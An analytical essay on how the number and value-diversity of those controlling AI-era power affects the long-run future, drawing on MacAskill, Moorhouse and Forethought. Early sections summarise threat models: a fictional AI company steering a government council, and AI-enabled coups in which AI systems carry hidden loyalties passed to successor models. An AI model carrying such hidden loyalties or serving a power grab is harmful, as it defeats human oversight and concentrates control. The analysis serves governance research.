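# How the number and diversity of power holders affects the expected value of the future

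## What is being compared, and how the value of the future is counted

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter a great deal to what people should do now. Longtermists and people who work on AI governance both ask how many people should hold power over that future and how different those people should be. A *power holder* here is a person or group whose values directly determine how some *share* of future resources is used. Nearly every share could belong to a handful of people, whose values would then shape almost everything that came after, or shares could be spread among billions of people with many different values. It isn't obvious which would be better, because a larger group is more likely to include someone wise but also more likely to include someone dangerous.

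Advanced AI might settle the matter within decades. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and lab executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. By 2035 the US economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and executives at Apex and an allied firm steer every major decision through the AI systems that draft and assess the options.

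MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, points out that the first wave of space settlement would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. Whoever sits on the council at that time would therefore decide how nearly all of those resources are used.

### Five distributions of power

The people at that table could be one ruler, a small group, one nation, a coalition of states or all of humanity.

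Dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) describe how one ruler could escape that dependence. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him, or hide this loyalty in systems that the army later deploys. Each generation of AI could then pass the hidden loyalty to the next. They think the best route to world domination might well start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

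A small group could use the same means, which is how the Apex story ends. The group might be company executives, government officials or both, with exclusive access to the best systems and no need to persuade a large human workforce that the plan is good.

One nation could become dominant if a feedback loop of AI improving AI let its economy outgrow the rest of the world combined, or if it reached space first and could defend what it claimed. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, allows for either the citizens or the rulers of such a country to hold the power. If the rulers hold it, "one nation" means a small group.

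The route to a coalition of states has received much less attention. A coalition could form if several countries each controlled something essential to advanced AI and all depended on one another. The current supply chain gives this idea some support. According to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, while three American companies control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. 80,000 Hours lists data centres in democracies outside the United States as one way to spread the ability to run AI systems.

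Power could stay with all of humanity if no developer gained a lasting lead and competition gave everyone access to strong AI. AI might also make direct democracy easier by helping to aggregate what people want. Governments could also deliberately keep power shared among everyone, for example by dividing space resources equally among all people alive.

### Voices, values and decision-making units

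Discussions of concentrated power often conflate how many people have a say, how different their *value systems* are (what each would want done with large amounts of resources), and how many independent units make decisions. One of these can be high while another is very low.

Nick Bostrom's term *singleton* helps with counting units. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic containing billions of people with widely varying goals. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, but if one goes bad, there is no other society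 to overtake it, take in its refugees or show its people a better model.

| Distribution | People with a say | Range of values | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | One | One value system | One |
| Small group | A few to a few hundred | Often narrow, if members share a background | Usually one |
| One nation | Millions, or only its rulers | One country's range, or less | One |
| Coalition of states | Up to billions | Wider, depending on the members | One per member, unless they pool authority |
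| All of humanity | Billions | The full human range | One under a world democracy, very many if individuals own separate shares |

A larger group of power holders does not always have more diverse values. Ten colleagues from one AI lab who seize power together may want much the same things, which ten strangers drawn from the whole world probably would not. Forethought assumes that power holders differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen living people do, and concedes that this is an especially serious flaw for small groups, which are likely to be close-knit. A better measure is the *effective number of power holders*, which is the number of independent value systems that would give the same spread of outcomes as the actual group, whose values are partly similar.

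### A scale from extinction to the best achievable future

Comparing the five requires a number for how good each outcome is. Moorhouse and MacAskill fix two points on the scale. Extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of what a very well-informed observer would expect. Humanity could reach such a future if things went exceptionally well, and it need not be perfect.

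Gambles define the rest of the scale. The value of a future F, written v(F), is the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. For example, a future that scores 0.3 is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction. The scale is demanding, so a world could be wonderful by present standards and still score 0.01.

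Futures worse than extinction score below 0, and how far below depends on the moral view. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the worst feasible future at −1 on one view and at −10,000 on a second view, which limits how good the future can be but not how bad. The expected value of a distribution of power is the average score of the futures it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. A regime with a 10 percent chance of a future that scores 1, and a 90 percent chance of one that scores 0, has an expected value of 0.1. On the second view, adding a one-in-100,000 chance of the worst future would reduce that to about 0.

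The method works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and that obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Someone who thinks that some futures are incomparable can't use it as it stands.

### Linear and diminishing value

*Linear value* doubles whenever the resources devoted to it double. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing in all lives, is roughly linear at large scales. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value if the other galaxies were put to no good use.

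*Diminishing value* grows more slowly as resources grow. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy, free people live at any time, without war or needless suffering. Someone who cares mainly about such a future could get most of what they want from one solar system. In the same illustration, this future scores 0.8 on the two views with an upper limit on value and 0.0001 on the linear view.

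The worth of a small share of resources depends on whether value is linear or diminishing in resources. Suppose a power holder with the right values controls a tenth of all resources, and the other nine-tenths go to things that are neither good nor bad. If value is linear, the future achieves 0.1 of the maximum value. If a share s instead yields v(s) = 1.01s / (s + 0.01), a curve invented for illustration, the first 1 percent of resources gives about half the maximum value, and the same tenth gives about 0.92. Forethought assumes in its models that the correct values are linear, and adds that diminishing value would probably strengthen the case for diverse power holders.

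### Why most futures might miss most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that, unless people deliberately aim for the best outcomes, only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. The case is simplest for linear views, on which a future scores highly only if nearly all resources are put to nearly their best use, because the best uses are probably far better than typical ones. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This supports their claim, but it is weak evidence about what a galaxy could contain.

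They also offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N factors, such as how people treat digital minds, which theory of wellbeing they act on, and how they divide up space. Each factor is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the factors are multiplied, a single factor near 0 brings the whole product near 0. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is 2 to the power −N. With five factors, that is about 0.03, compared with roughly 0.48 for a future at the 99.9th percentile.

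This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one of these questions right may be more likely to get the others right too. If all five factors moved together perfectly, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 0.17. The true value presumably lies between the fully independent and perfectly correlated cases, so the model supports the direction of the claim much better than any particular number.

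Denying that value is linear does not easily avoid the conclusion that a great future is hard to achieve. If value has an upper limit that applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is probably so small a part of the total that value is close to linear over the range humanity can affect. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and goods and bads are capped separately, then tiny amounts of bad become decisive. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that devoting one part in 10^22 of resources to bad things could hold the future below 0.5. The views that do make a great future easy to achieve cap the net total of goods minus bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible, partly because adding a single happy solar system to a million galaxies of exactly balanced good and bad would raise the score from 0 to near the top. This is a serious objection,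 but many people's ordinary judgement that a common-sense utopia is close to ideal also carries some weight, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

People do hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet people build many aircraft. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, therefore examines whether people will aim at the good, and whether those who do could get much of what they want through moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party better off by its own moral view. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1 percent of what it could be; the essay gives his revised figure as 5 to 10 percent. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, but if they are even roughly right, the world is on course for only a small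 part of the value it could achieve, and the choice of power holders could make a large difference.

### By whose standard

A future's score depends on the standard used to judge it. Moral realists hold that some facts about value are true whatever anyone thinks, so they score each future against the correct morality. Subjectivists deny that such an independent standard exists. The simplest subjectivism ranks outcomes by the present preferences of whoever is judging, and more careful versions use the preferences the judge would have after some ideal process of reflection. On either version, the same future might score 0.9 for one judge and 0.05 for another.

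If anyone who reflected long enough, with superintelligent help, would find the right values and act on them, a dictator might do about as well as a world parliament. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay believed that reflection would have this effect, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the idea under both realism and subjectivism. Under realism, people may come to agree about what is right, but the truth could seem alien to them, and they might then decline to act on it or prefer not to learn it. Under subjectivism, nothing makes different people converge on one answer. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, and each could find that the other's ideal future loses most of the value. The subjectivist half of this argument seems stronger, since the realist half rests on a guess about motivation.

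Subjectivism also means that a claim in favour of shared power has to be about most judges. A man who expects to be the ruler and trusts his own values could consistently score his dictatorship near 1.

### Lock-in and existential catastrophe

A bad distribution of power would matter far less if people could undo it later. *Lock-in* is a state in which a distribution of power or a set of values can no longer change. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires only that some feature of the world stay stable for centuries or longer.

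Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could bring this about. Ordinary people have kept some hold on their rulers because rulers needed their labour and military service, and automation could end that need. A lasting lead in AI could shut out foreign challengers. Regimes have often changed when a leader died, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead leader's values. People might also fix their own values. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives the example of a zealot who edits his own mind so that he can never doubt his religion. How soon any of this might happen is a matter of judgement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. On that estimate, much would still be undecided in 2100.

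Lock-in connects the comparison to existential catastrophe, which writers usually define as the loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) also counts an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. A permanent regime could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died in setting it up.

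Whether a comfortable but mediocre regime counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Suppose the future has an expected value of 0.07 before a coup, and the new ruler then locks in a pleasant world worth 0.05. The best achievable future falls from 1 to 0.05, which is a catastrophe if we measure lost potential, but expected value falls by only 0.02. The comparison of power holders uses expected value, which captures small differences between regimes as well as disasters.

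### Fairness and legitimacy

People have reasons to share power that don't depend on any of these scores. Forethought sets aside two of them: extreme concentration is unfair, and many of the ways to bring it about, such as coups, are illegitimate. Some moral views count fairness as part of a future's value. 80,000 Hours notes that some philosophers consider justice and a say in one's own government good in themselves. If they are right, a benevolent dictatorship is worth less even when everyone in it is happy. Other views treat legitimacy as a limit on what anyone may do, whatever the outcome, so someone who holds such a view could oppose a coup that scored well. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process.

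## When dividing power works as a hedge

Suppose 10 percent of people hold the right values and everyone else would use resources for things that are neither good nor bad. A randomly chosen ruler has a 10 percent chance of producing a future that scores 1 and otherwise produces one that scores 0, for an expected value of 0.10. If everyone gets an equal share of resources instead, the future scores 0.10 for certain on a linear view, so the expected value is the same.

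Dividing power among a randomly chosen group of any size gives the same expected value as a random ruler or an equal split. Each member has a 10 percent chance of holding the right values, so the group will on average put a tenth of its resources to good use, whether it has three members or three million. This average stays the same even if the members closely resemble one another. The expected values also remain equal if some people would do harm. If 1 percent of the population would turn whatever they control into something as bad as the best future is good, the random ruler and the equal split both lose 0.01, leaving 0.09. Group size changes only the spread of outcomes, since a single ruler puts either all resources or none to good use, while a large group's result is close to the average.

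A small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values, and Forethought gives this as a reason to worry about concentrated power. In the discussion below *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a post by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a reader called OscarD replied that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people. If value is proportional to the share of power they hold, the two effects cancel exactly. MacAskill agreed that the argument against small groups works only if value rises less than in proportion to that share.

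The number of power holders therefore affects expected value only if one of the assumptions fails. Value might not be linear. Power holders might trade, argue, fight or vote, so that the value one share produces depends on who holds the others. Or the people who gain power might not be a random sample. OscarD suspected that power-seekers have worse values than average.

### When value does not rise in proportion to the share

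Suppose value equals the square root of the share of resources that people with the right values control. The equal split gives them a tenth, which is worth about 0.32. The random ruler still has an expected value of 0.10, because controlling everything is worth 1 and controlling nothing is worth 0.

Now suppose the future is worth 1 if people with the right values control more than half of all resources, and 0 otherwise. The equal split is worth 0, and the random ruler again has an expected value of 0.10. Groups of intermediate size have expected values between 0 and 0.10.

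| Randomly chosen power holders | Linear value | Square root of the share | Value needs more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.31 | About 0 |
| Everyone | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 |

Dividing power among ten people captures most of the gain with the square root, but loses nearly all the value under the threshold.

The value of the future could rise less than proportionally with the share of power in good hands for two reasons. The right values might have diminishing returns, or they might be linear but a minority could get much of what it wants by trading with people who want other things. OscarD had trade in mind when arguing that concentrating power is a bad gamble if 10 percent of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1 percent. Diminishing returns are the weaker reason, because if the cap is on the value of the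 whole universe, value is still almost linear in practice, and dividing power again has about the same expected value as concentrating it.

Moorhouse warned in the same discussion that views on which good things have diminishing value tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and that the amount of bad might grow with the number of actors. Whether this matters depends on how badness grows with the resources devoted to harm. Suppose again that 1 percent of people would do harm, and that a universe devoted to harm would score −10. If badness is linear, harm lowers the expected score by 0.10 under either arrangement, so the random ruler drops to 0 and the equal split to 0.22, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If badness follows a square root, the 1 percent of resources that harmful people control under the equal split lowers its score by 1.0, to −0.68, well below the random ruler's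 0.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether longtermists should care only about preventing existential catastrophe, gives an argument that badness grows in proportion to scale. Making a paradise ten times larger may make it far less than ten times better, but a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If that's right, harm lowers the expected value of both divided and concentrated power without changing which is better.

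Thresholds are less likely to come from ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it very implausible that value rises faster and faster as resources grow. A threshold could come from a project that works only at full scale, or from an institution that gives everything to the winner. The choice of target can also create one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half of the best feasible value. On a linear view without trade, an equal split that scores 0.10 has no chance of being mostly great, while a ruler chosen at random has a 10 percent chance, though the expected values are identical. Counting only the probability of a mostly great future therefore favours concentrated power, which is a mistake on a linear view.

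How resources are divided also affects what people can do to improve the outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises the possibility that groups will control territory in space roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement. Raising the share of people with good values from 10 to 11 percent would then add 0.01 for certain. With one ruler, raising the chance of a good ruler from 10 to 11 percent adds the same 0.01 in expectation, but will most likely make no difference.

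### Majority rule

People can't split every decision into shares. A world government has to permit a technology or ban it, and if it decides by majority vote, 51 percent of voters get their way completely.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how group size affects such votes. His *jury theorem* assumes two options, one of them right, and voters who each independently pick the right one with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of choosing correctly rises toward certainty as the group grows. If it is below one half, that chance falls toward zero. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98 percent. When each is right 40 percent of the time, the figures are about 25 percent and 2 percent.

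Majority rule by all of humanity therefore works very well if most people are more right than wrong about the question, and very badly if they aren't. In the population where 10 percent hold the right values, those values would always lose a vote against a single rival that everyone else supports, as in the threshold case. But if the other 90 percent split evenly among twenty incompatible ideals, each ideal would have 4.5 percent support, and the right values would win a vote in which the largest bloc takes all.

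Independence is also a strong assumption. Voters share schools, religions and news sources, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each voter is right 60 percent of the time on average, but their shared chance of being right varies from question to question, enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between any two voters. If that chance follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for uncertain proportions, the majority would be right only about 74 percent of the time, even with billions of voters.

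The theorem also assumes that voters are trying to find the right answer. People often vote for what they want, or to show loyalty to a group, and Forethought warns that a procedure good at giving people what they want may be bad at combining their best guesses about what is right. A majority could also ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly, whereas an equal split of resources would protect that minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a ban to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries, which, on a view that values only pleasure, may amount to a ban on the best goods that money can buy.

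### How many independent value systems a group contains

Hedging works by reducing spread, and similarity between power holders limits how far spread can fall. Give each of N power holders a score for how well they would use resources. Suppose that the scores all have the same variance σ², and that any two have the same correlation r. The variance of the group's average adds up N individual variances and N(N − 1) shared terms of size rσ², and divides the total by N². This gives

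variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

A group of M people with fully independent values would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of power holders:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

As N grows, the effective number of independent value systems approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, even a group containing every human being counts as at most ten independent value systems.

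| Power holders | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Ten colleagues from one AI lab might have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 and so be worth about 1.2 independent people. Adding more colleagues would barely increase that number, but adding one outsider with a very different background could help a good deal. The formula can't properly account for the outsider because it assumes that every pair is equally similar.

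Correlation here reflects uncertainty about whatever people have in common. The share of people who hold the right values could be 1 percent or 30 percent instead of the assumed 10 percent, and dividing power more finely doesn't protect against a wrong guess. In the square-root example, again with a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the expected score of an equal split among all of humanity from 0.32 to about 0.28, which is still nearly three times the random ruler's score.

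Surveys of people's present values are only a rough guide to r, because the values that matter are those power holders would have after reflection. Reflection could lower the correlation. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. But if everyone reflected with the help of the same AI adviser, the correlation might rise.

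The effective number measures spread and is the wrong measure for estimating the chance that a group includes a rare kind of person. If one person in 10,000 has some valuable moral insight, a group of a million will contain about a hundred such people on average. If the group's effective number is ten, a reader who treats it as a group of ten people would wrongly conclude that it probably contains none. People can share most of their outlook, which makes the effective number small, while a few of them still differ greatly from the rest.

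### Hedging between moral views

So far the argument has assumed that one set of values is right. People who must choose how to distribute power don't know which set that is, and many think this uncertainty is itself a reason to share power. Their argument has four premises. First, we should be uncertain which value system is right. Second, someone who is uncertain should give weight to each value system that might be right. Third, giving a value system weight means using some of the resources according to it. Fourth, sharing power among actual people leads to resources being used in this way.

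Few would deny the uncertainty, but people mostly disagree about whether giving weight to a moral view means giving it resources. The best-known theory of moral uncertainty implies that it often doesn't. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that a morally uncertain person should, where possible, maximise expected choice-worthiness. An act's choice-worthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is true. Its expected choice-worthiness is the sum of these strengths across theories, each multiplied by the person's credence in the theory (how likely they think it is to be true).

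Suppose someone has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in three value systems with equal stakes. Under each system, value increases linearly with the resources devoted to it, and resources used in other ways have no value. Giving everything to the likeliest system has an expected value of 0.40, while dividing resources in proportion to credence has an expected value of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. Maximising expected choice-worthiness therefore means giving all resources to the likeliest system, even though it is probably wrong.

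Dividing power does better when each additional share of it adds less value. If the value each value system achieves is the square root of its share, giving everything to the most likely one still yields an expected value of 0.40, but proportional division yields about 0.585. A slightly more lopsided division does best, at 0.587. If value rises with the logarithm of the share, exactly proportional division is best. Someone who accepts this theory will divide power only when doing so raises expected value, and will otherwise concentrate it.

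The theory also requires people to compare stakes across moral views, and the method they choose can change which option looks better. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two options. The cautious one has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The bold one has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. They divide credence equally among three views: value has no limits, value has limits in both directions, and value has only an upper limit. The cautious option wins easily if the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on all three views. The options come out nearly equal if each view has the same overall variance. The bold option wins easily if one compares the views in pairs, based on where they seem to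 agree. A choice between an equal split of power and a promising ruler could be similar, so people who agree on all the probabilities might still disagree about the choice.

Risk aversion is another reason to hedge, but the scale from extinction to the best future already accounts for it, because the scale is built on choices between gambles. A risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed 10 percent of the best future to a 10 percent chance of all of it, even if they think moral value is linear, so they score the equal split above 0.10. Being averse to variation in the scores as well would count the same caution twice.

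Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues against moral risk aversion in general, on the grounds that when considering a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. This reasoning seems weak when applied to lock-in, because people may choose only once who controls nearly all future resources, with no later decision of similar size to make up for a bad result.

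### Parliaments, bargains and proportional shares

Other theories replace the weighted average with a compromise. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The version they favour uses proportional chances voting, so an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. This always gives a small faction something to bargain with, which it would lack under majority rule.

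Such a parliament could decide how to allocate power. If value is linear in resources under every theory, and each delegate wants all the resources for their own theory, no deal improves on the vote, which amounts to choosing a ruler by lottery. If resources have diminishing returns under every theory, all the delegates prefer a guaranteed share to a proportional chance of getting everything, so they would agree before the vote to divide power. The parliament therefore favours division in the same cases as before, and adds no separate reason for it when value is linear.

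Bargaining theories come closer to making division the default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat a person's decision as a negotiation among inner parties committed to different moral theories. They use John Nash's solution, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get if talks failed. Greater credence in a theory can give its party greater weight. Suppose two theories, with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, both value resources linearly and get nothing if talks fail. The parties would give the first theory the share s that maximises s^0.7 × (1 − s)^0.3. That share is 0.7, so each theory gets resources in proportion to its credence.

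Even here, a lottery that gives the likelier theory a 70 percent chance of everything would be worth exactly as much to both parties as the split. Preferring the split requires a further reason, such as diminishing value or a dislike of leaving serious decisions to chance. In an early version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged maximising expected choice-worthiness superior to bargaining, but in the published version (2024) they call it an open question whether bargaining or one version of that theory is better.

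Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend division more directly in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. In their opening case, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. Some large donors already do something similar. The grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, for example, divided its funds among several "worldviews".

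Simple proportionality goes wrong when the parts of a plan interfere with one another, as Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, ten giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another as water rises. One theory counts all the animals equally, so it favours saving the canaries. Another counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe, so it favours saving the giraffes. Strict proportionality requires blocking each shaft halfway, which kills every animal. Leaving both shafts open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, which is better than a coin toss between the shafts according to both theories. In another example, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. If she divides her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Giving everything to malaria nets would be better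 according to both theories.

To deal with these cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues treat each theory as the owner of a share of the money, free to spend it or strike deals with the others. In their illustration, giving half to each of the opposed charities is worth 0 to both theories, while putting all the money into malaria nets is worth 3 to each and is the Nash solution. Multiplying one theory's stakes by ten doesn't change the result. This is an advantage over maximising expected choice-worthiness, under which a theory that someone barely believes can determine every decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. But real people who share power and can't make deals would get the bad results in both cases.

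The way people bundle decisions also affects the result. In an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on preventing extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, under which the spending matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters much more. If she considers both decisions together, she follows each theory on the decision that matters more under it, so she kills nobody and spends the money on preventing extinction. If she takes them one at a time, bargaining between the theories leads to a coin toss each time. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should treat everything she can decide now as one choice. An actual assembly of power holders would face the same problem, and might lose much of the benefit of its diversity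 by voting on one issue at a time.

These theories concern one person who divides her own resources among views according to her credences. Sharing power among real people instead divides resources according to how many people hold each view, and the two need not match. If someone has a credence of 0.3 in a view that only one person in a million accepts, an equal split gives that view a millionth of the future. People also spend much of what they own on themselves. If the 10 percent with the right values spent half of their shares on private projects, an equal split would score 0.05 on a linear view (though a random ruler with the same habits would do no better). This seems to me the weakest step in the case for hedging, because an equal split hedges over the values people have, which may be a poor sample of the values that might be right.

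### What a hedge costs

Hedging lowers expected value when value is linear in each view's share of power. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, dividing power in proportion to credence yields 0.055 less than backing the most likely view, a loss of about 14 percent. In this case, a planner who cared only about expected value and could reliably install a ruler with the most likely values should do so.

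People who argue about the distribution of power usually can't choose what the ruler will value. If the ruler is a random draw from a population with the same proportions, the expected value is also 0.345, so hedging doesn't lower it. When 10 percent of people hold the right values, a ruler is better than an equal split on a linear view if he is more likely than a random person to hold them, which means a chance above 10 percent. The chance must be above 32 percent with the square root, and above 92 percent under the steeper curve used earlier as an illustration, on which the first 1 percent of resources gives half of all value. It is doubtful that the people who actually seize power would meet even the 10 percent threshold.

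Someone who is sure of his own values may think that the objection applies to him, and that he should seek power himself. Forethought takes this seriously. If reflection never leads different people to the same values, each person can count only on his own share of power. Someone might hold a billionth of all power, in a world on course for one hundred-millionth of the value he could achieve by ruling it. If he multiplied his power a hundredfold over a lifetime, he would raise the value of the future by about one part in a million. If reflection does lead many people towards the same values, the future is likely to be far better, and ordinary work to improve it could plausibly achieve more than that. Forethought concludes that people should act mainly on the second possibility, because more is at stake there. This conclusion depends on how much one person can do by ordinary means, and it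 would not persuade someone who was already close to ruling the world.

### Keeping the ability to correct errors

A hedge protects against being wrong now. Dividing power might also help people discover that they are wrong and change course, which would raise expected value even if value is linear.

Suppose that 10 percent of people start with the right values, and that everyone else has a chance c of adopting them later. If c is the same in both cases, a random ruler and an equal split both have an expected value of 0.10 + 0.90c, so giving people time to change their values doesn't by itself favor sharing power. Sharing power is better only if it raises c. If a sole ruler has a 20 percent chance of correcting his values and members of a diverse group each have a 40 percent chance, the expected value is 0.28 with the sole ruler and 0.46 with the group.

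One reason to expect such a gap is that a ruler who took power alone may be surrounded by dependents who won't press an unwelcome argument, whereas another power holder is freer to disagree. Forethought guesses that most of this benefit comes from going from one power holder to tens or hundreds, or from one like-minded group to several. Power holders with rare values could also use their own AI labour to develop the strongest case for those values and present it to the others. Forethought thinks adding people stops helping in this way at around 10,000, because a group that size would probably include someone willing to have AI systems build the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. All of these numbers are guesses, and the benefit disappears if power holders listen only to their own friends and flattering AI systems.

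Argument can also spread errors. Forethought notes that some false ideas might be so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them, and people in constant contact would be more exposed to these ideas than people who live apart. If power holders with the right values have a chance d of losing them, the expected value becomes 0.10(1 − d) + 0.90c. Because so few start out with the right values, discussion helps on balance as long as c is more than a ninth of d. If most started out with the right values, discussion could do more harm than good.

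To correct mistakes, people must also be able to undo earlier decisions, and having many power holders doesn't ensure this. An irrevocable treaty dividing the galaxies equally among eight billion people would spread power as widely as possible, yet if most of the owners later discovered a grave mistake, they could do nothing about the shares of those who disagreed. A group whose members each hold a veto might be unable to change anything. A single government with short terms and free elections could correct its mistakes more easily than either.

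MacAskill therefore proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. It would probably include very low existential risk, many moral views able to flourish, and major decisions made through careful reflection. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests practical steps in this direction, including international laws that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

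Openness has a downside when it leaves dangers in place. In one example from the same paper, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would make every later period 5 percent worse by reducing moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the freer world is worth 1 when it survives, the expected values are 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government would be the better choice only if the extinction risk it removed were above 5 percent. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post, suspects that most forms of lock-in that move us away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. If so, even a very large reduction in extinction risk might not justify a world government that could never be changed.

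## How much people's values differ, within and between countries

Dividing power works as a hedge only if the people who share it have different values. The correlations used so far to describe similarity were invented, but large surveys provide some real ones. On most questions researchers have asked, two people from the same country differ nearly as much as two people from anywhere in the world.

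### Generosity, revenge and patience

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which Gallup ran in 2012 with about 80,000 people in 76 countries. These countries contained about 90 percent of the world's population, and each had a representative sample, usually of about 1,000 people.

To measure altruism, interviewers asked people how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a comparable sum in local currency, and how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. For positive reciprocity, they asked about returning favours and thanking a helpful stranger with a present. For negative reciprocity, they asked how willing people were to take revenge, even if it left them worse off, and to punish unfair treatment of themselves or others. For patience, people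 chose between money today and more money in 12 months, and rated their own willingness to wait. The choices were hypothetical, but the researchers had selected the questions that best predicted people's behaviour in experiments they ran beforehand with real stakes.

Only 12.3 percent of the variance in altruism is between countries, and the rest is among people within the same country. The between-country share is 12.0 percent for positive reciprocity, 7.0 percent for negative reciprocity and 13.5 percent for patience. Country averages still differ. Average altruism is 0.26 standard deviations above the world average in the United States, Canada and Australia, and 0.22 below it in Eastern Europe. (A standard deviation measures how widely individuals are spread around the average.)

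The share of variance that lies between countries is also the correlation between two random people from the same country. If that share is 12.3 percent for altruism, the correlation is 0.123. The typical gap in altruism between two such people is then √(1 − 0.123), or 94 percent, of the typical gap between two people drawn from the whole sample, so the citizens of one country cover much of the human range of altruism.

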